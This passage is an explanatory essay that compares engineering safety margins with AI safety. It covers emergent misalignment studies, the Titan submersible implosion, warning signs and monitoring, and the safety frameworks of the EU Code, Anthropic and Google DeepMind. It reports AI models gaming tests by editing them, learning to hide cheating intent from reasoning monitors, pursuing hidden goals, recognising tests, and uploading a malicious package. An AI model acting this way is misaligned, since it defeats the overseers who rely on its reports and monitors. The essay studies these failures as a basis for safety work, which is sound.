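Two studies from 2025 reported something more like a true transition. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), one found that models learn the internal direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, and the other, by Arnold and Lörch, found that behavior changes well after the size of the training updates peaks. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for such a transition in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Training the model on risky financial advice did produce emergent misalignment. But the internal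 signal that was supposed to mark its onset appeared only once, at around step 200, without a matching change in behavior, and didn't recur in later phases of training.

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random changes of increasing size to the weights of four small open models and gave each altered version 80 harmful requests. Refusals held steady up to a certain size of change, then collapsed almost all at once. The models' general ability, by contrast, declined gradually from the start. Peng and colleagues call the range where refusals held steady a safety basin.

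A basin's width resembles a safety margin and can be measured in any one direction, but it varies with the direction. *AsFT* (2025) reports that models tolerate far larger changes along the direction in which safety training had moved them than along a harmful one. Peng and colleagues themselves cite earlier work in which ten harmful training examples were enough to undo the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. A basin that is wide in random directions may therefore not protect a model against harmful training, much as the Tacoma bridge's reserve against a steady wind did not protect it against flutter.

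In some models, safety may decline more gradually at the edge of the basin than it appears to. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a repair method after which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost its safety more slowly as the random changes grew.

### Slopes that look like cliffs

A gradual change can look abrupt because of how researchers score it. Rao and colleagues cite Rylan Schaeffer and others, who argued in 2023 that many gains in AI ability looked sudden because researchers used all-or-nothing metrics. Smoother metrics showed steady progress.

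Studies of emergent misalignment usually have a second AI model grade each answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and count the answer as misaligned if it scores below 30. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and training lowers their average at a steady pace:

| Average score | Answers counted as misaligned |
|---|---|
| 90 | practically none |
| 70 | 1 in 32,000 |
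| 60 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 2.3% |
| 40 | 16% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 20 | 84% |

When average capacity has fallen from 90 to 60, a tester who samples 400 answers will more likely than not find no misaligned ones. Over the next 30 points, the rate of misaligned answers climbs to 50 percent, even though the model is changing at the same pace as before.

Actual graders make this worse. Nadaf's grader gave only about ten different scores, so the misalignment rate mostly counted how often it gave one particular score. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, regraded the same answers with different graders and different rules for borderline scores, and got misalignment rates from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

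Some direct evidence suggests that the underlying change is smooth. Nadaf measured how much more probable a prepared misaligned answer became relative to a prepared good one. This relative probability can shift long before the model writes the misaligned answer. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the first training step indicated which questions would shift most over the next 375 steps, with a correlation of nearly 0.8. Nadaf also steered an untouched copy of the model toward misalignment. As the steering grew stronger, the rate of misaligned answers went from 0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent, a steep rise without a jump.

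*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports another smooth relationship. In most runs, misalignment rose along a logarithmic curve as the model's error on the training data fell. That error sometimes drops very fast early in training, so misalignment could still appear to jump when plotted against time.

The same illusion is possible in theory. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, the alignment lost to harmless fine-tuning grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time early in the run. If it grows exactly that fast, only a sixteenth of the loss has occurred by the halfway point, and half of it occurs in the last 16 percent of the time. The proof assumes that the model starts out perfectly aligned and that training at first barely changes the weights alignment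 depends on.

The metric objection is a good reason to doubt claims of a special transition inside the model, but it is much less reassuring to someone who has to decide whether the model is safe. Users receive the model's answers, so if the rate of harmful answers rises from 0.1 to 50 percent within a short stretch of training, they are exposed to that rise regardless of how the average score changed. The cracked plate likewise breaks all at once even though its crack lengthens smoothly.

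Engineers have a critical crack length for the plate and a growth law that they can apply to other plates of the same steel. Nadaf's measure has neither so far. No one knows what value would be dangerous, and the measurements come from one model. The measure rose when the model trained on insecure code, but it also rose when the model trained on the same code in an educational setting, and the educational versions of the model went on to give slightly more misaligned answers than the insecure ones.

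*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a growth law. Li, Dai and colleagues used the model's internal representations from before fine-tuning to measure how similar each of 822 test questions was to the harmful training data. The more similar the question, the more harmful the model's answers became, with an average correlation of 0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. A developer could use this to predict where damage from a given dataset will be worst.

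But small details can make the prediction wrong. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut emergent misalignment by about half on average. And when Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, the average harmfulness of the answers varied by 50 to 75 points out of 100, depending on the tokens. Some of that variation is sampling noise, since each average came from 30 answers, but the similarity measure explained almost none of the rest. A planted trigger phrase, like the one in Souly and colleagues' poisoned models, can produce an even sharper change in behavior.

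### Training that restores

Fatigue cracks don't heal, so of two identical plates under identical loads, the one that has been through more cycles is never the stronger. This lets an engineer set a retirement age. Concrete is an exception because it keeps gaining strength for years after pouring, but engineers know to expect the increase and know its rate fairly well.

Further training can move a disposition either way. *Activation Steering* reports that steering the Llama model toward honesty lowered its misalignment rate from 40.7 percent to between 21 and 24 percent without retraining. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), misaligned models were trained further to make their answers more consistent. The rate of misaligned answers fell in at least 72 of the 75 runs for any passing score between 20 and 40, so the direction of the change, at least, didn't depend on the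 metric here.

Rao and colleagues trained their Qwen model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. When the good and bad answers were similar in length, the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again. In an earlier version of the experiment, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. About 40 of them removed the misalignment, and the second round of bad advice failed to bring it back. This apparent immunity came from the difference in length.

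A model that recovers its old score may also differ from the model it was before. The consistency training had less effect on the most severely misaligned answers. In Anthropic's experiment, ordinary safety training made the cheating model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent on longer tasks. Nadaf tried to edit misalignment out of a model's weights, but the same push as before brought it back. A test that covers only ordinary conversation would give such a model its full safety factor.

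A developer therefore can't infer from a model's age or the amount of training it has had whether its disposition is weaker or stronger than last year's. A plant operator can inspect a plate every 11 months because the Paris law limits how far a crack can grow between inspections. If a model's weights stay fixed, time matters little, and a measured disposition should hold as long as people use the model in the same way. After any further training, even on harmless data, the developer has to measure the disposition again. During that training, tests would have to be frequent enough to catch a change like DeepSeek-V3.1's, which went from undetectable to severe in fewer than 35 steps.

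## Whether failure can be seen coming

Frequent tests can catch a sudden change in a model only if something measurable changes before the harm occurs. Structural engineers require extra strength where failure would come without warning. Maintenance engineers sometimes leave a part in service because they trust that a warning sign will appear before it fails, which is safe only if they know how long before failure the sign will appear.

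### Extra strength where there is no warning

Concrete resists squeezing well but cracks easily when stretched, so builders cast steel bars into the side of a beam that bending will stretch. With a moderate amount of steel, an overload makes the bars yield, meaning that they stretch permanently without breaking. The beam sags and wide cracks open. Aspire's *Perspectives on Structural Behavior and Redundancy* describes laboratory tests in which such a beam kept sagging under a nearly constant load. Engineers call this ability to deform before breaking ductility. With too much steel, the concrete on the opposite side crushes before the bars yield, and the beam sags little beforehand. Adding steel can therefore make a beam stronger but its failure more sudden.

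The American Concrete Institute's *Building Code Requirements for Structural Concrete (ACI 318-19)* (2019) allows for the difference with a strength reduction factor, φ. The designer multiplies a member's calculated strength by φ and checks that the result is at least as large as the load, which already includes its own factors. ideCAD, a maker of structural design software, lists the values for beams and ordinary columns, and another software company gives the value for spiral columns in StructurePoint's *Bar Stress Near Tension Face Equal to fy, (fs = fy)*:

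| What gives way first | φ | Calculated strength needed for a load of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Steel stretches | 0.90 | 111 |
| Concrete crushes, in a column with a steel spiral | 0.75 | 133 |
| Concrete crushes, in a column with separate steel ties | 0.65 | 154 |

A tied column that would fail by crushing has to be about 38 percent stronger than a beam that would stretch first. For the weight of a building's occupants, which has a load factor of 1.6, the overall safety factor is 2.46 for the column and 1.78 for the beam.

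Columns also need a larger safety margin than beams because their strength depends more on the concrete, which varies more in quality than steel, and because a column usually holds up more of the building. Comparing spiral and tied columns gives a better idea of how ductility alone affects the margin. A continuous spiral keeps gripping the core after the outer concrete has flaked off, so the column shortens visibly before it collapses. A tied column needs 15 percent more calculated strength than a spiral one.

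To find out which failure would come first, designers calculate how far the outermost bars have stretched when the most compressed concrete has shortened by 0.3 percent, the point at which the code assumes that it crushes. Common reinforcing steel yields at a stretch of about 0.21 percent. If the bars have stretched no further than that, φ is 0.65 for a tied member. If they have stretched at least 0.3 percentage points further, the software company Bentley describes the ductility as ample, and φ is 0.90. In between, it rises in a straight line:

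φ = 0.65 + 0.25 × (stretch − yield stretch) / 0.003

φ is 0.77 when the bars have stretched 0.35 percent. According to StructurePoint (2026), the 2025 edition of the code keeps this scale but caps φ for some members that carry both bending and compression.

A visible sag is a useful warning only if nothing else breaks first. A flat concrete floor can sag between its columns, but a column can also punch through it, leaving a cone of concrete around the column head. Structure magazine's *Addressing Punching Failure* warns that this can happen with little notice, before the floor's steel has yielded. Designers therefore have to make the floor strong enough against punching that it sags first.

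### The time between detectable damage and failure

Engineers often check machines and aircraft for damage that has already begun. The P–F interval is the time between potential failure (P), when a developing fault first becomes detectable, and functional failure (F), when the part stops doing its job. A worn bearing, for example, may vibrate more for weeks before it becomes noisy, and then run hot for a few days before it seizes.

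Suppose the interval between a bearing fault becoming detectable and the bearing failing averages 12 weeks, and mechanics check the bearing every 4 weeks. A fault that becomes detectable just after one check goes unnoticed until the next, which leaves an average of 8 weeks for the repair. If the repair takes 2 weeks, the interval has to be at least 6 weeks. If the intervals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 weeks, 2.3 percent of them are shorter than that. This is the stress-strength calculation again, with the time available as the capacity and the time needed as the load. The rule that mine operators must inspect hoist ropes every 14 days similarly depends on broken wires being visible for much longer than 14 days before a rope fails.

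An engineer who knew when parts wear out could simply replace them before then. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines showed in 1978 how seldom this works. Their report for the US Department of Defense sorted types of aircraft component by how the failure rate changes with age:

| Failure rate as the component ages | Share of component types |
|---|---|
| High when new, then low, then rising sharply | 4% |
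| Steady or slowly rising, then rising sharply | 2% |
| Rising slowly, with no distinct wear-out age | 5% |
| Low when new, then constant | 7% |
| Constant throughout | 14% |
| High when new, then constant | 68% |

Only 6 percent had a definite age at which they wore out. For 89 percent, an old component was no more likely to fail than a middle-aged one, so replacing it on a schedule achieved nothing. For most of them it did harm, because new components failed more often. (Simple parts such as tires and brakes do wear out, but most aircraft components are complicated assemblies.)

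A part that doesn't wear out at a predictable age can still show warning signs before it fails. A stone can chip a turbine blade on any flight, but the chip may take weeks to become a dangerous crack. Airlines therefore replaced many scheduled overhauls with inspections of the parts' condition. AI developers are in a similar position, since they can't judge the state of a model's disposition from its age.

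### The *Titan* submersible

In June 2023 the submersible *Titan* imploded on its way to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people on board. OceanGate, the company that built it, was relying on a warning system to make up for not knowing how long the hull would last.

According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), OceanGate originally wanted a hull rated for 6,000 meters with a safety factor of 2.25, which means a failure depth of 13,500 meters. It chose a carbon fiber cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. Carbon fiber is light, and a cylinder has more usable room than the sphere that most deep submersibles use, but nobody had taken people that deep in a hull like this. There were warning signs in the first full-size hull. People on board heard cracking on several dives in 2019, and an employee then found a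 crack. The director of engineering refused to approve that summer's trip to the *Titanic* and lost the job soon afterward, but OceanGate did retire the hull.

OceanGate lowered its required safety factor to 1.25 for the second hull, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*. A stress analysis predicted that the new cylinder would implode at about 7,500 meters, nearly twice the depth of the wreck. The analysts included a knockdown factor for small irregularities, like the one for rocket tanks, but otherwise assumed a perfect shape and straight fibers.

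In July 2020 a one-third scale model of the new design imploded at 2,800 meters. OceanGate stopped a test of another model at 2,500 meters because the sensors showed it was about to fail. (The Canadian investigators put the two failures at 3,000 and 3,300 meters.) Both models had wrinkles in the carbon fiber. To reduce wrinkling, the manufacturer built the full-size cylinder in five layers and cured each one before adding the next. Wrinkles formed anyway, and OceanGate ground the raised areas flush, which cut through some of the fibers and left the wrinkles under the surface in place. OceanGate never built a model by the five-layer method to find out where it would break.

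| Depth | Meters | Relative to the dives to the wreck |
|---|---|---|
| Failure depth implied by the original goal | 13,500 | 3.52 |
| Predicted implosion of the second hull | 7,500 | 1.95 |
| Pressure test of the finished hull, 2021 | 4,200 | 1.09 |
| Dives to the wreck | 3,840 | 1.00 |
| Implosion on dive 88 | 3,363 | 0.88 |
| Implosion of the 2020 scale model | 2,800 | 0.73 |

When a contractor asked about fatigue, OceanGate answered that its acoustic system would detect damage in real time, as it had on the first hull. Carbon fibers make a noise when they break. Eight sensors inside the hull picked up these sounds, and a computer counted each one above a set loudness as a hit. A former director of engineering told investigators that 30 hits in one dive turned the pilot's display yellow and 50 turned it red, meaning the pilot had to abandon the dive. The Canadian investigators could not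 establish the exact thresholds. The count reset for each dive. OceanGate assumed that a deteriorating hull would gradually become noisier until it sounded like the earlier hulls and models, and could then be retired safely.

On 15 July 2022, as the *Titan* came up from dive 80, people aboard and in a boat on the surface heard a loud bang. Passengers and crew were told that the hull had shifted in its metal cradle. The chief executive looked at the sensor data and told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens."

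The sensors had recorded a burst of sound and a sudden jump in the readings of some strain gauges, which measure how much the hull deforms. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, strain had until then risen in a straight line with depth. On the next three dives, the line was curved over roughly the first 500 meters and straight below that. The board concluded that layers of the cylinder had probably separated. Near the surface the separated layers deformed independently, but deeper down the water pressed them together and they behaved like a single wall again.

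The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found a similar change at a gauge on top of the cylinder. In August 2021, strain rose 21 percent faster over the first 300 meters than over the whole dive. Four days after the bang, it rose 98 percent faster. The board was less sure that the bang marked the start of the damage, because OceanGate had not inspected the hull thoroughly afterward.

OceanGate missed the change because it plotted strain against time, which made dives hard to compare. Engineers normally plot strain against load, which for a submersible means depth. The *Titan* reached the wreck twice more that month, and the strain readings did not get worse. It then spent months outdoors in a Canadian parking lot, where any water in the hull could have frozen, and in 2023 a ship towed it about 2,900 miles through the open ocean. American investigators believe the hull suffered further damage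 after dive 82 but don't know how. The monitoring system ran only during dives, so it could not have recorded damage during storage or towing.

Dive 88, on 18 June 2023, was the first deep dive of the year. The hull imploded at about 3,363 meters, although it had reached 3,840 meters on 13 earlier dives. About five seconds before the implosion, the support ship received a message that the crew had dropped two weights. The American investigators call this standard procedure at that depth, while the Canadian investigators say it was earlier than usual and nobody knows why. The implosion destroyed the sensor data, so nobody knows what the pilot's display showed.

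### What a warning sign needs

OceanGate was not foolish to think that carbon fiber might give notice, since its first hull and one of its models had done so. But relying on a warning sign takes more than having seen it work before:

1. **A known link to the failure.** The acoustic system counted breaking fibers, but at least one of the separations was in the glue between layers. The sensors did pick up sounds on the dives after dive 80, though never enough to set off the alarm.
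2. **Enough lead time.** From the depth of the wreck, the crew needed about three and a half hours to surface and get out. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Findings from TSB investigation M23A0169*, published in June 2026, include the finding that nobody had tested whether the acoustic system would consistently give enough notice. In OceanGate's own tests, the time between the first change in strain and the failure varied. In 2015 a carbon fiber dome on an early model had failed with no warning from the strain gauges at all, probably because it buckled.
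3. **Tests to failure on comparable items.** OceanGate based its alarm levels on hulls and models made by other methods. Normal practice would have been to put full-scale hulls through hundreds or even thousands of pressure cycles. The Canadian investigators calculated that a flawless cylinder would have used less than 0.00001 percent of its fatigue life before the last dive. Using the weakest sample cut from the real cylinder's trimmed end, they got more than 82 percent.
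4. **Someone who acts.** The alarm made no sound, and investigators found no instructions for a yellow display. The chief executive, who wanted to keep diving after the bang, was also the pilot on the last dive. The US Coast Guard found that OceanGate used firings and the threat of them to discourage staff from raising safety concerns, as Schuler (2025), in *NTSB Finds OceanGate's Poor Design and Missed Damage Led to Titan Disaster*, reports.

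A warning sensor can also fail without anyone noticing. Three of the *Titan*'s eight acoustic sensors registered nothing on any of the 2022 dives for which data survive, and during a dive OceanGate had no way to tell a failed sensor from a quiet stretch of hull. A strain gauge measures only the material close to it.

### Minor violations

A model that might one day do something disastrous may first break small rules, for example by editing a test so that its faulty code passes. Small violations are common enough to measure. A developer needs about 16,000 answers to be fairly sure of noticing that a rate has doubled from 1 in 1,000, but about 16 million if the rate starts at 1 in a million, as it might for a disaster.

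Industrial companies have long counted small accidents for this reason, and the count has sometimes misled them. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. A panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had relied on its improving injury rates as a sign of safety. Those rates mostly reflected falls, cuts and similar injuries, which have different causes from an explosion.

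The evidence on AI models is mixed too. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, cheating on coding exercises was a sign of broader misbehavior but gave little warning, because the two rose at about the same time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as often but mostly did not become misaligned in other ways. A developer therefore can't tell how dangerous a model is from its rate of cheating alone.

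The amount of warning needed depends on when the warning sign appears. During training, a developer can stop at once and return to a saved copy of the model, so a few training steps of warning may be enough. In deployment, an agent may go from its first odd action to a harmful one in seconds, so only an automatic block would be fast enough.

### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This reasoning could be a much better warning of failure than a count of small violations, because a model may write down what it is about to do. Researchers at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a second model, acting as a monitor, caught far more cheating on coding tasks when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. Later that year, researchers at Google DeepMind found that models had trouble hiding a forbidden task from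 such a monitor when the task was too hard to do without writing out the steps.

A model's written reasoning is less closely linked to its behavior when the model doesn't need to write anything down. Anthropic found in 2025 that models given a hint to the answer often used it without mentioning it. Training can weaken the link further. When the OpenAI researchers penalized a model for writing about cheating, it learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning and went on cheating. Similarly, OceanGate's grinding removed the visible bumps and left the wrinkles underneath. In July 2025, researchers from several leading AI companies and institutes jointly called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and urged developers to check that new training methods don't destroy it.

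Honest reasoning can also mislead. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository in 2026, its written reasoning described the target as simulated. A monitor looking for an intention to cause real harm could have read all of that reasoning and found none. A monitor looking for the upload would have had a better chance of preventing the harm, if it could block the upload. Reasoning that people read only afterward can at best help prevent the next failure, like the strain data that OceanGate downloaded after each dive. A model that hides its intentions would be the hardest to catch, because it would have a reason to make its reasoning look harmless.

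### Internal measurements

Researchers can also look for warning signs in a model's internal numbers. They often use a probe, a simple formula fitted to the internal numbers from known examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and then applied to new ones. In 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, found that probes separated deceptive from honest answers well in several test scenarios, but not well enough to be a reliable defense.

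Internal measurements can detect things that a model doesn't write. For example, they indicated that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested without writing so. They may also change before behavior does. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained models on a mix of correct and incorrect answers. An internal pattern associated with misaligned characters became more active in some models that still passed the standard misalignment test. Researchers tracking internal signals in Qwen models also found one that shifted before behavior did, but another appeared without any matching change in behavior.

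Even an accurate probe raises many false alarms when the failure is rare. Suppose 1 answer in 10,000 is dangerous, and a probe flags 95 percent of dangerous answers and 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million answers, it flags 95 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 1 alarm in 106 is real. A developer can run a slower check on every flagged answer, but staff who see about a hundred false alarms for each real one may stop taking the alarms seriously.

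A probe for deception may miss recklessness, just as a strain gauge misses damage elsewhere in the hull. Further training can also shift the model's internal numbers so that an old probe no longer works, and its low readings may then be mistaken for good behavior. Developers can check for this by regularly running examples of known deception through the model and confirming that the probe still responds, much as OceanGate sometimes checked its acoustic sensors by striking the hull's titanium rings.

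### Making copies fail on purpose

AI developers can easily make identical copies of a model, train some of them into misbehavior, and record which signs appear first. This gives them a large advantage over OceanGate, because a second full-size hull would have been expensive and no two hulls are quite alike.

In 2025, Anthropic ran an exercise in which one group of researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and four other teams tried to discover it. The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's internals and training data, while the team that failed could only send the model messages. This was good evidence that people can find a planted problem when they know to look for one, but the exercise did not measure how early signs of a problem appear.

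To test lead time, a developer would save each copy at many points on the way to failure. If the developer made 59 copies fail in separate training runs and the sign appeared early enough in all of them, the developer could claim with 95 percent confidence that the sign gives enough notice in at least 95 percent of failures of that kind. The arithmetic is the same as for failure-free testing. A failure that arises in another way might not show the sign at all, much as OceanGate's five-layer hull did not fail like the models the company had used to set the alarm.

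## Safety margins in current AI rules and safety cases

Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 to give developers one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code uses "safety margin" in the looser policy sense, so an engineer would still want to know how large the margin is and what units it is measured in.

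### The EU Code

The margin comes from Measure 4.1 of the Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter covers models that pose a "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. *How to Comply with the AI Act* (2025), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives the current threshold as 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training.

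For each risk, such as help with biological weapons, the developer normally defines measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The tiers must be based on the model's capabilities and "may additionally incorporate model propensities". A developer can therefore meet the requirement without defining any tier by how the model is disposed to behave.

The developer then compares the model with the tiers, adding a margin that must "be appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin has to allow for capability gains after the assessment, for tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and for "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". Ebner listed similar allowances for an aircraft's safety factor, but the aircraft rules also gave a number, while Measure 4.1 has no number, formula or unit. A template that METR (2025), an AI evaluation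 organization, drew up from the Code requires only "appropriate safety margins".

A disposition can still affect the margin indirectly. Under the Code, training a model to refuse certain requests is a safety mitigation, and mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". A developer who relies on refusals therefore has to account for refusals that fail. The measure does not specify how much pressure refusals should withstand.

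Measure 7.2 requires developers to send a justification before release to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must include "details of the safety margins incorporated". Developers must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The second requirement may be more useful, since it resembles the rule for retiring a hoist rope once a given share of its wires has broken.

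Under Measure 7.6, developers must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, or if the model's capabilities or propensities change materially, for example through further training. If the change is deliberate, they must finish the new assessment before releasing it. Tying updates to changes in the model suits a disposition better than a fixed inspection date, because a few steps of further training can alter a disposition. For their most capable models, developers must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

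The Commission could not enforce any of this at first. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. The EU also postponed part of the AI Act in 2026, but Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, says the delay affects high-risk systems, such as AI built into regulated products, which come under separate rules.

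The Code is voluntary, and a developer may comply with the Act in another way. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces a clause under which following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Enforcement is difficult when each developer chooses its own tiers and margin. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over and cannot easily compare. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, finds the same problem in tests for biological risk, where developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Two companies could both report a "20 percent margin" and mean different things.

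### The margins developers state

Anthropic's safety policy once included a numerical margin. Its first version, from September 2023, aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the current model and one that would reach a dangerous level of capability. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It has a true zero, so the buffer was a ratio of the same form as the mine rope's factor of 6.

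How long such a buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that pace, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months. If progress doubled in the policy's sense, meaning two years of growth happened in one, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and the buffer would last about five months.

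Anthropic dropped the numerical buffer from its policy in October 2024, explaining in the changelog that "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" for confident predictions about the precise buffer needed. Developers instead had to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026 and still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

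Anthropic's current policy asks for "a strong argument" that a model will not cause or enable a given catastrophe. Its remaining numerical thresholds mark where the danger begins, without specifying how far below them a model should stay. For example, a model reaches one threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's original promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic now presents many of the strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

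Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes what it calls a safety buffer. The company sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level, low enough to flag a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. The threshold can draw on test results and expert judgment, but the framework doesn't specify the buffer's size. If a model triggers the alert and the company concludes that it is still far from the critical level, the company may adjust the threshold. A buffer that the company can resize after seeing the result gives outsiders little assurance, although the change is reasonable if the first threshold was too cautious. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, criticizes the framework more broadly for still relying on internal judgment.

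Google DeepMind does consider dispositions in a separate decision. Once a model is capable enough of stealth and of understanding its own situation, the company can accept the risk if safeguards have reduced it enough, or if it concludes that the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies needed to cause significant harm. In its framework, the company attaches no number to "very unlikely" and acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

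Some allowances are measured in time. The Code asks developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and the estimate may be a range or a probability distribution. If the earliest plausible date is nine months away and updates come every six months, the developer should get at least one more review before then. A release delay is different because its length doesn't measure how much pressure the finished protections will withstand. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed a release by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorized hacking, and might postpone it again in January.

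### Why capability is easier to measure

In a safety margin on capability, the model's capability corresponds to the load, because more capability is more dangerous, and the threshold corresponds to the capacity. Testers can usually tell which of two tasks is harder, and a model that can do the harder one can usually do the easier one. Testers can also help the model do its best. To measure a disposition to refuse, by contrast, they have to try to defeat it, and they can't know whether someone else will try a more effective method.

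A ratio of test scores isn't a safety factor, because it depends on which tasks the test includes. Suppose experts decide that a model becomes dangerous when it passes 80 of 100 tasks, and the current model passes 40, so the factor appears to be 2. If testers add 50 easy tasks that any model can pass, the model's score rises to 90 and the threshold to 130. The factor falls to about 1.4, although the danger is the same.

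Task length is a better unit because zero hours means no work. If a model becomes dangerous once it can complete projects that would take an expert 40 hours, and it can now complete 8-hour projects, the safety factor is 5. The factor drops to 2.5 if a user with better tools can get the model to complete 16-hour projects, and those tools may appear only after the model is tested.

The 40 hours is also a guess. Experts have to estimate the dangerous level of capability from the steps an attacker would need to complete and the help people already get elsewhere, because no one can test it by letting models cause catastrophes.

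A margin on capability also runs out as models improve. Anthropic expects that the argument against sabotage by a model may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the company wants the argument to include monitoring, restrictions and "evidence that AI models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". Developers therefore most need evidence about disposition when the capability margin, which is the easier one, is gone.

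### Safety cases that rely on good disposition

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer might make in a safety case into four kinds. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent the model from causing one, or that the model is trustworthy and would not cause one even if it could. For very advanced systems, the developer might have to defer to AI advisers that have earned its trust. Only the trustworthiness argument depends on a learned disposition.

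Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute sketched such a case in 2025 for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Developers would train the agent through debate, in which another AI system points out flaws in its answers. The case needs four claims:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game means that it is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest during use.
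4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

In engineering terms, the third claim is an assumption about how capacity changes over time. The researchers proposed to support it by continuing to train the agent while it works. Under the fourth claim, an occasional lie would not be a disaster, so the disposition does not have to prevent every lie. The second claim is the hardest to test, because a judge who could reliably check every answer would have little need for the debate.

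By 2026 developers were making arguments of this type about models already in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe misalignment across most situations, of a kind the company has not detected, is "very unlikely". It grades four supporting arguments in words:

| Evidence about hidden misalignment | Grade |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
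| Experiments with training designed to go wrong | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that these models actually received | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of the models' alignment | Unlikely |

Several weaker arguments can add up to a stronger one if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is misaligned, and an aligned model is four times as likely to pass a test as a misaligned one. One pass lowers that probability to about 6 percent, and a second, independent pass lowers it to about 1.5 percent. But if a misaligned model that passed the first test would always pass the second, for instance because it recognizes both as tests, the probability stays at about 6 percent.

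Anthropic lists that possibility among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". The same doubts apply to a safety factor. The grades are still informative, since a change from "very unlikely" to "unlikely" would show that the company had become less confident, but they don't measure how much worse conditions could get before the model misbehaved. A failure probability in a building code is only notional too, but code committees tie it to thousands of structures that have stood for decades, and AI developers have no comparable record.

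Older industries have also learned that a safety case can go wrong because its writers already believe the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for some thirty years. Developers who have worked for months with a polite and helpful model may be tempted to make the same assumption. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggested that regulators also review a case that the system is unsafe.

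### Limiting the load and testing above it

Engineers often have to use parts whose capacity they can't establish, such as the beams of an old bridge with no surviving drawings. They can limit the load on these parts. Authorities post a weight limit on the bridge, and boiler makers fit a valve that opens before the pressure gets too high. The valve works whether the pressure comes from a hot fire or a blocked pipe, so the designer doesn't need to predict the cause.

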